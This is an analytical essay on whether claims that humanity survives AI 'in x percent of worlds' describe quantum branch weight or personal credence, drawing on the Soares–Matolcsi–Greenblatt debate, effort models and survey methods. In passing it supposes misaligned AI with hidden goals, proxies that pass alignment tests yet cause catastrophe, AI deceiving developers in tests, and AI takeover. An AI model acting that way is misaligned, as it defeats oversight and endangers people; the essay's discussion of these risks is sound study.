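The same commenter also claimed that AI research might well kill everyone in every branch that descends from the present. Another commenter agreed that people shouldn't confuse branches with possible futures, but objected to the word "every" and gave the example of a very reliable computer. Suppose the probability that cosmic rays flip a given register, a small unit of storage, is 10⁻¹². A calculation fails only if errors occur in 20 registers, and because of error correction, each error requires ten physical registers to flip. Failure therefore requires 200 flips, which have a probability of 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰.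 A civilisation that performed 10²² operations per second would expect one failure in about 10²³⁷⁰ years, yet the calculation still fails in some branches. The Earth is far less predictable than this computer, so the objector considered it practically certain that humanity survives in at least some branches.

A claim about nearly all the weight is much easier to defend than one about every branch, because it allows for any number of branches where people survive by a fluke. The first commenter conceded that the example was poor and retreated to the weaker claim. Under that claim, the exceptional branches might have so little weight that we would do better to hope we are wrong about quantum physics than to hope we end up in one of them.

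The two still disagreed about how readily branches diverge, but both thought that most of their uncertainty about AI came from ignorance rather than branching. The objector also left open whether the surviving branches would result from something like a change in the weather or from an absurd coincidence of cosmic rays. The surviving share depends largely on which it is, because weather routinely differs between branches, while 200 simultaneous bit flips caused by cosmic rays have so little weight that no one will ever see them.

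### If alignment is easy

The argument for a settled outcome does not favour doom. If our civilisation already does far more than alignment requires, many unlucky accidents would have to coincide to destroy it. If it would take ten independent accidents, each with even odds, about 0.1 percent of branches would be doomed. Soares's 20 percent could then be a credence of about 20 percent that we are in this position and 80 percent that we are in the opposite one.

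*Success without dignity*, an older essay on how humanity might avoid an AI takeover without showing much competence, takes the optimistic position seriously. It says that making roughly human-level AI systems do what their developers intend could turn out to be cheap and easy, in which case such systems would greatly outnumber the misaligned ones. It also says the problem may be "fiendishly hard".

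Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) describes both possibilities for survival. The dangers might be easy to avert, like the millennium bug, a fault in how computers stored dates that people feared would cause chaos in 2000. Or the most pessimistic writers might be right that superintelligent AI would doom us. The paper argues that if history could be rerun many times, the outcome would probably be more "pre-ordained" than a 50 percent credence suggests.

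These reruns differ slightly from branches. Forethought imagines many civilisations that we couldn't distinguish from our own but that had slightly different starting conditions, so an existing AI model might have hidden goals in some of them and not in others. Branches that start today all share the same model, so in this respect their outcomes should be more alike than those of reruns.

Near-certain survival is harder to defend than near-certain doom. If alignment is hopeless, building a sufficiently powerful AI is enough to kill everyone, but humanity could still be destroyed if alignment is easy. *Success without dignity* points out that someone might deploy a dangerous system even if the technology to make it safe existed. A less powerful AI could also help people destroy themselves. For reasons like this, a participant in the debate with Soares guessed that the chance of survival if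 alignment is easy is about 95 percent, not 99.9999 percent. Forethought argues that near misses with nuclear weapons already show that survival was not guaranteed.

This changes the correlation between branches only slightly. Suppose a forecaster thinks that μ is practically 0 if alignment is hard and 0.95 if it is easy, and her credence in survival is 20 percent. Her credence that alignment is easy must then be about 21 percent. Her ρ is 0.94, very close to Clara's, even though she expects 5 percent of the branch weight to be lost if alignment is easy.

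### Laws and decisions

Someone can be confident that alignment is hard without being confident that the outcome is settled. Asked on the podcast Clearer Thinking whether superhuman AI would kill us all, Soares answered yes, if we build it soon with "anything remotely like modern methods" and anything like our current understanding. His answer is conditional, as is the title of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If his answer is true, it should hold like a law in practically every branch where someone builds AI that way, but it doesn't establish how many such branches there are.

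Suppose Soares is right about current alignment methods, and a treaty will stop such systems from being built in branches with 20 percent of the weight. If everyone in those branches survives and everyone else dies, μ is 0.2. A forecaster who knew all this would be extremely pessimistic about those methods, yet her ρ would be 0, like Anna's. To reach Soares's view about branches, she would also have to believe that companies and governments will build such systems either in nearly all branches or in almost none. Soares seems to expect them to do so in nearly all, since he has written that, by default, humanity launches a lethal AI because it can't stop itself. This claim about institutions and competition may be true, but no theorem about machine learning could establish it.

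Mathematical results about alignment don't always settle the outcome either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives conditions under which an AI that pursues a proxy for what people value can pass a wide class of alignment tests and still cause a catastrophe. If the proof is correct, it is correct in every branch. But, as the paper notes, the proof shows only that such proxies exist. Estimating how likely a catastrophe is would require a probability distribution over the proxies an AI might acquire, which the paper's model doesn't include.

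If a training method nearly always produces a disastrous proxy, then nearly every branch that relies on the method ends in disaster. But if the proxy depends on accidents during training, the same theorem is compatible with disaster in some branches and success in others. Claims that alignment is easy don't settle the outcome either, because they describe what developers could do, and survival also depends on whether developers do it.

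### Effort when the outcome is settled

Soares addresses the question of why anyone would work on AI safety if the outcome is already settled. He asks whether you would give up in a fully deterministic universe merely because its fate was already fixed, even though you didn't know whether it would live or die.

An outcome can be settled partly by what people will do, rather than settled whatever they do. The program's answer of 63 is fixed before the program starts, but only because the computer will do the arithmetic. If someone unplugs the computer, no answer appears. Similarly, humanity might survive in nearly every branch because researchers in nearly every branch will work hard and find a solution. Philosophers' accounts of choice often don't require an open future. *Decision and foreknowledge* assumes that facts about the future are as fixed as facts about the past, and still describes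 a decision as a choice among available acts.

A more practical worry is that effort has less effect on a settled outcome. Forethought compares two campaigns to get a bill through a city council, each with even odds of success. In one, the councillors are undecided. In the other, the mayor has already taken a side, most of the council will follow, and the campaigners don't know which side it is. Lobbying the councillors seems more worthwhile in the first case.

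To make this precise, the paper assumes that a unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, whatever those odds are. Doubling the odds raises a 50 percent chance to 67 percent, but it raises a 1 percent chance only to about 2 percent. The gain from a small effort is then proportional to μ(1 − μ). A forecaster who doesn't know μ has to average this over her beliefs, and the result is

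E[μ(1 − μ)] = p(1 − p) − Var(μ) = p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

The last step uses the definition of ρ. Ben, whose ρ is 1/3, should therefore expect two thirds as much from a small effort as Anna does, and Clara should expect nothing from it.

The penalty is often milder than that. Forethought applies the model mainly to whether a civilisation that survives achieves a mostly great future. The paper's preferred distribution gives only about 10 percent credence to a share between 0.1 and 0.95, so the outcome looks almost predetermined, but the expected effect of effort falls by only about 60 percent. Forethought expects a smaller reduction for survival because we have more evidence about it.

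Clara can also reject the assumption behind the formula. Suppose the difficulty of alignment is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units, humanity will put in exactly 50 units of effort in every branch, and it survives if its effort exceeds the difficulty. Then p is 50 percent and ρ is 1. One more unit of effort in every branch raises p to 51 percent. If the difficulty lies between 50 and 51, the extra unit takes humanity from dying in every branch to surviving in every branch, which changes the odds from zero to infinity. Otherwise, it changes nothing. Forethought acknowledges that its formula doesn't apply when the power of effort depends on the chance of success, as it does here.

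One person can add an extra unit in nearly every branch, because people's decisions rest largely on their characters and reasons, which are much the same in all the branches that start today. If a researcher decides to spend the next year on alignment because she thinks the problem is urgent, her future selves will do so in nearly all of them. She is like a programmer who fixes a bug before the program starts, so that it returns 63 in every branch.

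How much her work can be expected to achieve is a separate question, which Matolcsi has raised as an objection to Soares's most extreme figures. In the example, though, the gain of one percentage point depends on the width of the range of possible difficulties. If that range ran from 0 to 10,000 units and humanity put in 5,000, one more unit would add only a hundredth of a percentage point. If the range stayed at 100 units but effort varied by a few units between branches, the outcome would be slightly less settled, and the extra unit would still add one percentage point.

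## The view that chance still decides which branches survive

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* proposes that surviving branches compensate the AIs in lost branches for sparing people, so it matters how much weight the surviving branches have. In the comments, the post's author, David Matolcsi, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticized in detail Soares's guess that the outcome is already settled. Matolcsi accepts that a credence in survival isn't a share of branches. But he and Greenblatt argue that accidents affect who works on AI safety and how much they get done. If that work changes humanity's chances at all, the accidents must change them too, so the surviving share can't be astronomically small.

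They targeted the surviving share in Soares's illustration of 75 necessary accidents, which is 2⁻⁷⁵, or about one in 38 sextillion. Soares picked 75 because at that point survivors could no longer get a single star even by trading a whole universe for it. He says he never meant it as an estimate of the actual share, which he suspects is much smaller for people who really are doomed.

### One researcher and one random bit

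Greenblatt uses Soares as an example. He supposes that Soares is 35 and that, if Soares had never existed, the probability of an AI takeover would be higher by 1 in 10 billion. Greenblatt says that a far lower figure would be surprising and might be a reason for Soares to act differently. Soares exists only because of chance events at his conception, which Greenblatt treats as a single random bit that could have produced someone else. If that bit alone moved the probability of takeover by 1 in 10 billion, 75 bits should be able to move it at least as far, and 1 in 10 billion is nearly four trillion times 2⁻⁷⁵.

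We can write this as a lower bound. Suppose a helpful accident happens in branches with total weight w, and it raises the proportion of that weight in which humanity survives by Δ. The other branches can't contribute less than nothing, so

μ ≥ w × Δ

If the conception was equally likely to go either way, w is ½, and the surviving share, counted from just before the conception, is at least 1 in 20 billion.

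That branch point is 35 years back, so Greenblatt also gives a version that starts only ten years back. Perhaps ten random bits could change the weather or which children are born, so that Soares avoids an illness and works one extra week. A week is about a thousandth of a 20-year career, which makes the gain about 1 in 10 trillion. Since all ten bits must have the right values, w is 1/1,024, and the surviving share is at least about 1 in 10 quadrillion. This is still more than three million times 2⁻⁷⁵, and Greenblatt thinks there are surely more efficient ways to use the bits.

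Matolcsi looks only one year ahead and argues in the other direction, from the size of the share to the value of the work. He thinks that someone as important to the field as Soares has at least a 0.1 percent chance each year of dying, becoming seriously ill or ruining their career in a scandal, and minor illnesses cost people weeks. He estimates that after a year, a branch at the 90th percentile of luck will contain about a hundredth of a year more of Soares-quality work than the median branch. But if the overall share is 2⁻⁷⁵, the share in the luckiest tenth of the weight can't be more than ten times that, or about 2⁻⁷². A hundredth of a year's work is then worth at most 2⁻⁷², and a full year at most about 2⁻⁶⁵. (Matolcsi, who was rounding generously, wrote 2⁻⁶².)

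All three versions assume that quantum randomness affects births and illnesses. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (2012) argues on physical grounds that everyday luck has a quantum origin. Nerve signals vary in their timing by about a millisecond, which the paper traces to quantum fluctuations in water, and by its rough estimate this is enough to randomise a coin toss. *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025) is more cautious. It accepts that cosmic rays can damage DNA and cause cancer, but it finds no evidence that decisions in mammals are generally sensitive to one neuron firing once. Instead, it describes constant noise throughout biological systems. That is enough for Greenblatt's argument, because illnesses and conceptions only have to differ between branches, even if none can be traced to a single particle.

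The argument doesn't require safety work to be helpful. A reader of *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a forum post, believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell. If so, the lucky branches are the ones where illness kept the researchers from working, and the bound on the surviving share is the same.

### Malaria as the alternative

Matolcsi argues that either the surviving share isn't astronomically small, or a researcher's life's work makes an astronomically small difference. In the second case, Soares should work on malaria instead, because it is fairly easy to calculate how many years of life a bednet saves. Matolcsi allows that work worth 2⁻⁶² a year might still be justified when so much is at stake, but he would recommend malaria work if Soares's exponent had been 100.

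Whether an effect is too small to matter depends on how many lives we count. According to a figure in *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, someone who donates £3,000 a year can save 1.2 lives a year, or 24 over a 20-year career. To do as much good, a safety researcher must save at least 24 lives in expectation.

| Lives at stake | Lives saved by a career that lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion | Effect a career needs to match the donor |
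|---|---|---|
| 8.3 billion (people alive now) | 0.8 | 1 in 350 million |
| 10¹⁶ (including future people) | 1 million | 1 in 400 trillion |

The larger number follows from a claim by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk part 1* sets out to challenge calculations of this kind. Bostrom argues that, even on the most conservative assumptions, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving 100 million lives. That implies 10¹⁶ lives at stake. An effect near 2⁻⁷⁵ is far too small on either row of the table, so anybody who thinks safety work has so little effect on average does face the dilemma.

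Pessimists may not be justified in using the larger number. *High risk, low reward* argues that, under a range of assumptions, reducing existential risk is less valuable when the risk is high. For example, if humanity survives AI but then faces a 20 percent chance of extinction every century, it can expect only about four more centuries. With 13 billion births a century, about 60 billion lives would be at stake, including those of people alive now, and Greenblatt's hypothetical career would save about six of them. Pessimists who expect humanity to be safe after it survives AI can still use the larger number.

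Greenblatt's 1 in 10 billion is low compared with other people's guesses. The least favourable case in *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives the whole field a 1 percent chance of lowering the risk by 1 percent, which is 1 in 100 million for each of 10,000 researchers. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates 49 in a million for one additional career, with a model it calls extremely naive. None of these numbers is based on measurements, but even 1 in 10 billion is enough for Greenblatt's argument.

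The commenter mattmacdermott suggested a way out of the dilemma. You might think that one person's life's work can't make a difference but that many people's work can, and do your part for the same reasons you vote. Soares's answer instead depends on what the average effect of a career leaves out.

### An average over worlds

Greenblatt's 1 in 10 billion is an average over everything he doesn't know about alignment, including whether the logical facts would make Soares very helpful or useless. He pointed out that this is a problem, because the question was what happens across the quantum branches, which all share the same logical facts. He wasn't sure how to repair the argument, but he thought it was roughly right.

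The average gives a lower bound only on the expected share, which is the forecaster's credence in survival. Someone who already gives humanity a 20 percent chance learns nothing from a proof that this number must be above 1 in 20 billion. Soares was talking about the share in worlds where Earth really is doomed, which an average over all worlds doesn't limit.

A model by Owen Cotton-Barratt, from an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, shows how far apart the two can be. He imagines a problem that people solve completely once they have put in a certain amount of work, and not at all before then. They don't know the amount, even to the nearest power of ten, so he spreads his credence evenly over a logarithmic scale. If the amount lies somewhere between x and y, the chance that one more unit of work solves the problem, when people would otherwise put in z, is

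1 / (z × ln(y/x))

Suppose alignment takes somewhere between 100 and 100 million careers, and humanity will put in 10,000. The chance that this is enough is one third. One more career raises that chance by about 7 in a million, which is worth about 60,000 of the lives of people alive today, far more than the donor's 24. All of this gain comes from the unlikely case in which alignment takes more than 10,000 careers but no more than 10,001, and in every other case the extra career makes no difference in any branch.

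If a random bit at somebody's conception decides whether the extra career happens, and nothing else varies between branches, the surviving share is one half in the borderline case and 0 or 1 in all the others. A researcher in this example should clearly choose alignment over malaria, and should also believe that if humanity fails, it will almost certainly fail in every branch. According to Matolcsi's dilemma, she can't reasonably do both.

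In a real case, more than one career varies between branches, so the borderline region is wider. But the argument still can't set a minimum for the share in a doomed world. Forethought assumes that effort multiplies the odds of success, so if the share is 2⁻⁷⁵ and a lucky accident doubles the odds, the share in the lucky branches rises only to 2⁻⁷⁴, a gain as tiny as the original share. The gain of 1 in 10 billion must then come from other worlds, where success was less unlikely.

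### What Soares claims about doomed worlds

Soares claims that if a population doesn't come close to solving the problem, a great many chance events would have to change before those same people solved it. In that case, he wouldn't be shocked if survival took more than "a few epileptic seizures and a well-placed thunderstorm". He says he isn't claiming that fewer than one in 2⁷⁵ possible human populations would succeed.

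Greenblatt's 35-year example does not undermine this claim, because Soares already accepts that accidents can change far more over decades. He has no idea how many bits a good outcome would take starting from the 1880s, when accidents could have replaced Hitler with a charismatic statesman who loved science.

Soares answers the malaria dilemma by saying that he doesn't know what kind of world he lives in. In some of the worlds he finds plausible, the share counted from the present is far above 2⁻⁷⁵. He says that his choices get their meaning from the worlds where choices affect survival, whether or not the outcome is determined. This is a good answer, and it requires little optimism. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a career has to lower the risk by 1 in 400 trillion on average. A researcher could meet that standard with a credence of one in a billion that he lives in a world where his career lowers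 the risk by 1 in 400,000.

If "doesn't even come close" in Soares's claim means that ordinary luck couldn't make up the difference, a tiny surviving share follows almost by definition. The more informative question is how likely humanity is to fall that far short, given that it is going to fail. It might instead fail by a margin that luck could have covered.

The effort model gives some idea of what Soares would have to believe. A share of 2⁻⁷⁵ corresponds to a difficulty about ten standard deviations above the average effort. Suppose a forecaster who puts survival at 50 percent learns that the difficulty exceeds the average effort. If her uncertainty about the difficulty was three times the spread of effort, she should give a probability of only 0.1 percent to a share below 2⁻⁷⁵. If it was ten times the spread, the probability rises to 32 percent, and it passes 50 percent only at about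 15 times the spread. Even these figures are probably too favorable to Soares's side, because a bell curve makes extreme luck almost impossible, whereas a war or a sudden change of government can alter a decade of effort at once.

### What is left of the disagreement

Ben Pace, another commenter, thought the discussion might have got stuck on a confusion between the ratio of different quantum worlds and a person's uncertainty about that ratio. Both can look like a probability of survival, but he didn't think they had the same implications for how to act. Pace is right about Greenblatt's calculation, and Greenblatt had partly made the same point himself. The criticism is less fair to Matolcsi, who had told Soares twice that he understood the difference and still thought the share of surviving branches was far above 2⁻⁷⁵.

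Soares and Matolcsi had also been using different branch points. Soares had written about survival depending on the positions of atoms "at the last minute", which Matolcsi took to mean the final 60 seconds. Soares meant whatever date Matolcsi considered relevant, and Greenblatt pointed out that this could be more than a decade before the end. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi had asked why the count should start from the present rather than from 200 years ago, since his bargain only requires the survivors to be a civilisation roughly like ours.

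Once we fix the branch point and the condition, they agree about most cases:

| Surviving share | Matolcsi and Greenblatt | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Counted from several decades ago | far above 2⁻⁷⁵ | very likely above 2⁻⁷⁵ |
| Counted from 2024, averaged over all the worlds that seem possible | far above 2⁻⁷⁵ | above 2⁻⁷⁵, because it is in some of them |
| Counted from 2024, if Earth is in fact doomed | far above 2⁻⁷⁵ | probably below 2⁻⁷⁵, but he is open to argument |
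| Counted from the last moments before a takeover | tiny | tiny |

The third row is a real disagreement about the world. Matolcsi's best argument here, which doesn't mention the value of anyone's work, is that the world seems too chaotic for the share of surviving branches to be as small as 2⁻⁷⁵ over five years. In his example, someone attacks Taiwan with nuclear weapons, which stops the development of chips, and the president of El Salvador hears a good pitch for designer babies and legalises the experiments, which work. The story is absurd, but if it takes four independent steps, each with a chance of one in a thousand, its weight is one in a trillion, which is 38 billion times 2⁻⁷⁵. It would take eight such steps to get below Soares's figure, and this is only one of many possible routes.

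The possibility of delay also undermines Soares's distinction between early and late branch points. An accident today that postponed advanced AI by 40 years would leave the problem to many people who haven't been born yet, and some of the possible populations would be much better at solving it than ours. If such a delay has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, and the new population has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, then at least one in a billion branches survives, however poor the present population's chances are. Soares could reply that the same institutions would survive the delay and fail again, or that it is already too late for an accident to cause such a delay. He says the answer depends on how much time is left, and there is less now than in 2024.

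On balance, Matolcsi and Greenblatt seem right that 2⁻⁷⁵ is too low for most worlds in which humanity is heading for failure but still has years to go. However, Matolcsi said he would accept one in a billion as Soares's answer, and both he and Greenblatt admit that shares of about this size would make the proposed bargain difficult. A forecaster who thinks the share is either practically 1 or one in a billion has a ρ of practically 1, like Clara's, and should still say that the outcome is settled in nearly all branches.

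Chance could decide the outcome in the ordinary sense only if accidents were common and important, and luck in who becomes a safety researcher probably isn't important enough. Suppose that 4,000 people might have entered the field and that each had an even chance of doing so. The number who did would typically differ from 2,000 by about 32. If each career changes humanity's chances by 49 in a million, the highest of the estimates above, this difference would change them by about 0.15 percentage points on average. Wars, elections and changes of leadership at the main AI companies could have much larger effects, if they turn out differently in different branches.

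## The view that "fraction of worlds" only states a credence

Most people who write "in 20 percent of worlds" would say that the dispute about 2⁻⁷⁵ doesn't concern them. They use "world" to mean a way things might be for all they know, and the 20 percent is their credence that the actual world is of the kind they describe. When they write "worlds where alignment is easy", they mean the possibilities in which it is easy, and they aren't making a claim about physics.

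A LessWrong commenter traced this use of "worlds" in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, to at least 1943, 14 years before Everett proposed many-worlds. David Lewis treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and a credence as a probability distribution over possible worlds. In those terms, "humanity survives in 20 percent of worlds" is an ordinary way to state a credence of 0.2, as long as the 20 percent is a share of belief rather than a count of worlds.

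### Worlds as hypotheses

A LessWrong user asked where the forum's talk of "worlds where the alignment problem is relatively easy" came from, and whether it had a mathematical model. One person answered that it has almost nothing to do with quantum mechanics and that most users had picked it up from one another. They suggested Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, as a model. Suppose a computer program generated everything we observe, but we don't know which program. We give each program a starting probability, higher for shorter programs, and discard those whose output doesn't match what we see. Each remaining program is a world we could be living in. If the programs in which alignment is easy have a fifth of the remaining probability, alignment is easy "in a fifth of worlds".

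One such world can contain a great many branches. A program that solved the Schrödinger equation for the whole universe would be a single hypothesis, and it would generate all the branches together. (To predict what one observer sees, it would also have to specify whose observations to print.)

The answer describes its model as rough because it leaves out logical uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know a digit of pi can talk about worlds where it is odd and worlds where it is even, although only one kind is possible. "Worlds where alignment is hard" may be like this. If the difficulty of alignment is a mathematical fact, then either these worlds or the ones where alignment is easy are impossible, but talking about both is still useful for stating a belief.

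An Everettian might object that the two readings are closer than this suggests. According to *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026), nearly all our beliefs in a branching universe, except those about fundamental physics, are probably beliefs about where in it we are. For example, if we include all the branches that have split off since before the shuffle, the card in the envelope may be red in some and black in others, and people in both have the same evidence. The bettor's 50 percent could then be a share of the total weight of the branches that contain someone in her position.

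This may work for some physical facts, such as whether a particular AI model picked up hidden goals in training, but it can't work for mathematics. Even for those facts, the result isn't the surviving share μ, because it includes many branches that split from ours before the card went into the envelope or the model finished training. Those branches don't show what will happen in the branches that start today.

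### What the idiom is good for

Talking about worlds makes it easier to reason conditionally. Suppose a researcher thinks it 30 percent likely that humanity will survive without her help, 50 percent likely that nothing can save it, and 20 percent likely that the outcome is still open to influence. A project that raises the chance of survival by one percentage point in the third case, and does nothing in the others, raises the overall chance by 0.2 points. To choose between such projects, she can ignore the other 80 percent and ask what would help most "in worlds where my work matters". Averaging over all three cases would give her the same ranking with more arithmetic. The shortcut fails if a project does harm in the worlds she has left out, for example by delaying useful technology when alignment was easy anyway.

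The phrase "fraction of worlds" misleads when people treat possibilities as places. In the thread about the program that returns 62, one commenter wrote that if annihilation has a 99 percent chance, 1 percent of worlds are guaranteed to have survivors. That is true if the 99 percent is a share of branch weight, but if it is a credence, there may be no survivors outside branches of negligible weight. Someone who misses this may take comfort in survivors who don't exist, or make plans that depend on them.

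The commenter who devised the 62 example did not object to "possible worlds" and only wanted people to stop calling them Everett branches. "Timelines" is a riskier word than "worlds" because it suggests histories that actually happen.

### A distribution of risk over "worlds"

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which the health economist Bates entered in a 2022 contest on AI risk, took talk of worlds unusually literally. Bates put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent, but thought the spread of risk over possible worlds mattered more than any single figure. The essay's preferred conclusion was that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent.

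Bates adapted a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which a catastrophe requires several conditions to hold. Bates's version has six: developers have strong incentives to build capable AI agents, aligning them is hard, nobody deliberately orders them to wipe out humanity, some of them seek power in harmful ways, they gain enough of it to disempower humanity, and this amounts to an existential catastrophe. Bates asked 42 people, mostly readers of internet forums interested in AI risk, for the probability of each condition given the earlier ones. Multiplying the typical answers gives a risk of 18.7 percent.

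Bates then had a computer simulate 5,000 forecasters. For each one, it picked a random respondent's answer to the first question, another's answer to the second, and so on, and multiplied the six answers together. Each product was the risk in one "world".

The products tend to be low. Six answers of 60 percent multiply to about 5 percent. Four answers of 60 percent and one of 10 percent multiply to about 1 percent, and a final answer of 100 percent leaves that unchanged. About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3 percent, and about one in twenty had a risk of 50 percent or more.

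The 1.6 percent figure is the geometric mean of the odds, an average that gives a lot of influence to very small risks. Several readers objected that the credence is instead the ordinary average of the 5,000 risks, which is 9.65 percent. One reader imagined a game that you win if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second has either a 2 percent or a 98 percent chance of heads, and you have no idea which. Your chance of winning is either 1 percent or 49 percent, so your credence should be the ordinary average, 25 percent. If you win $80 for two heads and otherwise lose $20, you gain $5 on average, so you should play. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 9 percent, which would lead you to refuse.

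Bates's own results rule out 1.6 percent as a credence. In those results, 7.6 percent of worlds have a risk above 35 percent, and these worlds alone add at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7 percent, to the overall risk.

The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no aliens. To explain it, Bates borrowed an example in which God tosses a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none. The average misleads here because we want to know whether there are any civilisations, not how many to expect. But in the AI model, each world's number is already a probability. If God tosses a coin to choose between a 3 percent risk and a 33 percent risk, the overall risk is 18 percent.

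Even the ordinary average depends on how Bates mixed the answers. When each respondent's six answers stay together, the average risk is about 17 percent, because people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others. In a reader's extreme example, Aida answers 10 percent to all six questions and Bjorn answers 99 percent. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94 percent, which average 47 percent. If we choose at random between Aida and Bjorn for each question, the average falls to 2.6 percent.

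Bates defended the emphasis on distributions with a better example. Suppose your house has a 10 percent chance of catching fire each year. Then a builder tells you that the chance is 50 percent for houses wired by an electrician called Smith and 1 percent for other houses. If you think it 18 percent likely that Smith wired yours, your credence in a fire this year is still 10 percent. But now you know to find out who did the wiring, and then either replace it or stop worrying.

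How hard it is to align an AI and whether a misaligned one could overpower us are largely settled already, like who wired the house. Developers' incentives may vary more across branches. Each of Bates's worlds is a different combination of values for such unknowns, but an unknown that is already fixed has the same value in every later branch. So the finding that half of worlds have a risk below 3 percent doesn't mean that half of the branches are fairly safe.

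The survey didn't collect the information needed to treat the risk in each of Bates's worlds as the share of branches lost there, and so to read the results as beliefs about μ. Another reader imagined two respondents much like Anna and Clara, who both put doom at 50 percent. If everyone were like Clara, a survey that asked only for the overall risk would still produce a single world with a 50 percent risk, which none of them believes in. The spread in Bates's results shows how much the respondents disagree with one another, which may be very different from how unsure each of them is about μ.

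### When nobody knows the chance

Lewis's principle is a rule for what to believe when you know the chance of something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* compares chance to an expert whose opinion a reasonable person adopts. Philosophers have amended the principle for cases where evidence about chances conflicts with the chances themselves, but nearly all accept something close to it.

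The principle is less helpful when you don't know the chance. Lewis imagines someone who is 27 percent confident that a coin's chance of heads is 50 percent, 22 percent confident that it is 35 percent, and 51 percent confident that it is 80 percent. This person should have a credence of 62 percent in heads, which is the same kind of average as p = E[μ]. But the principle doesn't determine the 27, 22 and 51. Someone who swapped the 22 and the 51 would have a credence of 49 percent in heads and still satisfy the principle.

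Lewis also rejects as absurd the idea that your credence must match the coin's actual chance even if you do not know it. So a forecaster who puts survival at 20 percent has not necessarily reasoned badly if the surviving share is close to 0.

We can learn about a coin's chance of landing heads by counting heads. We have no such record for advanced AI, and we can't replace it by treating every possibility as equally likely. Steeger and Read (2026), in *Everettian chance in no uncertain terms*, retell a puzzle about a factory that makes cubes with sides between 4 and 5 centimetres. If every length is equally likely, the average side is 4.5 centimetres. If every face area from 16 to 25 square centimetres is equally likely, the average area is 20.5 square centimetres, but the square of 4.5 is 20.25.

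The difficulty of alignment raises the same problem. Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic scale gave a one-third chance that 10,000 careers would be enough. If every number from 100 to 100 million were equally likely instead, the chance would be about 1 in 10,000.

Some Everettians claim to derive credences from the physics, so many-worlds might seem able to supply the missing beliefs. In one derivation, by Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll, Alice measures a spin with equal amplitudes for "up" and "down" but hasn't seen the result. One screen shows the spin, and another shows a heart for "up" and a diamond for "down". A second experiment is the same except that the symbols are swapped. Alice and the first screen, considered on their own, are in the same state in both experiments, so she should have the same credence in "up" each time. Likewise, Alice and the second screen are in the same state in both,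 so she should have the same credence in a heart each time. But the heart means "up" in one experiment and "down" in the other, so "up" and "down" must be equally likely.

Steeger and Read find a common core in this derivation and its rivals, which differ on what a branching person is uncertain about. They argue that chances in an isolated system should depend only on that system's state, and that states related by the right kind of symmetry should give the same chances. They answer the charge of circularity by arguing that an Everettian needs to assign only chances of 0 or 1 to say when a branch is isolated.

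The wider dispute continues. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) concludes that no viable derivation exists, while *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* suggests that branch weight could let us derive Lewis's principle itself from weaker assumptions than we would need in a single universe. Barrett and Chen (2025), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle*, reach the principle by starting instead from credences that don't depend on the order of a series of trials.

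Even a successful derivation would not determine what a forecaster should believe about μ, since nobody knows the total weight of the branches in which humanity survives AI. Alice can assign one half because she knows the amplitudes. If she didn't know whether the device gave "up" a weight of 50 percent or 90 percent, she would have to average over the two, like Lewis's bettor.

### Probabilities that depend on the framework

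An essay posted on LessWrong in 2026 argues that the available evidence doesn't settle the credence either. It calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks would agree on it given the evidence. The probability that a known asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, because astronomers accept the same mechanics and each new observation narrows their estimates. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism. Another year without a catastrophe fits the pessimists' and optimists' accounts about equally well, so it gives either side little reason to change its estimate.

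The essay compares frameworks to programming languages. A scenario with a short description in one may have a long description in another, and under the Solomonoff approach each extra bit of description halves the scenario's starting probability. Suppose the pessimistic account gives doom a 90 percent chance, the optimistic one gives it 10 percent, and the evidence fits both equally well. If a framework describes the pessimistic account in three fewer bits, that account is favoured by 8 to 1, and the credence in doom is 81 percent. If it instead describes the optimistic account in three fewer bits, the credence is 19 percent.

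One reader replied that the world already contains more than enough evidence about algorithms, politics and economics for an ideal reasoner to settle the matter. The essay assumes, without really showing, that this evidence is so uninformative. Rival accounts can make different predictions about present systems, such as how often they will deceive their developers in tests. Still, the essay describes the current debate fairly well, since published estimates are as far apart as 10 percent and 99.99 percent. As a remedy, it proposes that the two sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources, and on what each sign would imply.

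If the essay is right, the surviving share still has a definite value once we choose a branch point and define survival. The share depends on the definition, and a phrase like "permanent loss of humanity's potential" leaves open what would count as permanent. Only beliefs about the share's value would be non-canonical. "Humanity survives in 20 percent of branches" would be true or false, but reasonable people could disagree about it for a very long time. A forecaster might do better to give a range of credences than a single number. The range would describe the state of the evidence, not how survival varies between branches.

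### Rewriting claims about timelines

A sentence states a credence if replacing "in x percent of timelines" with "I am x percent confident that" leaves its meaning unchanged. A claim about branch weight needs a branch point, and a person can be more or less confident that the claim is true.

| Original sentence | What it is about | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| "In most timelines where alignment is easy, we survive." | credence | "If alignment is easy, I think we will probably survive." |
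| "Whoever wins the 2028 election, the other candidate wins in at least a tenth of timelines." | branch weight | "Each of the two candidates wins in at least 10 percent of the branch weight after today." |
| "We are probably doomed in nearly every timeline, but we might survive in nearly all of them." | both | "I am 80 percent confident that the surviving share after today is below 1 percent, and 20 percent confident that it is above 90 percent." |

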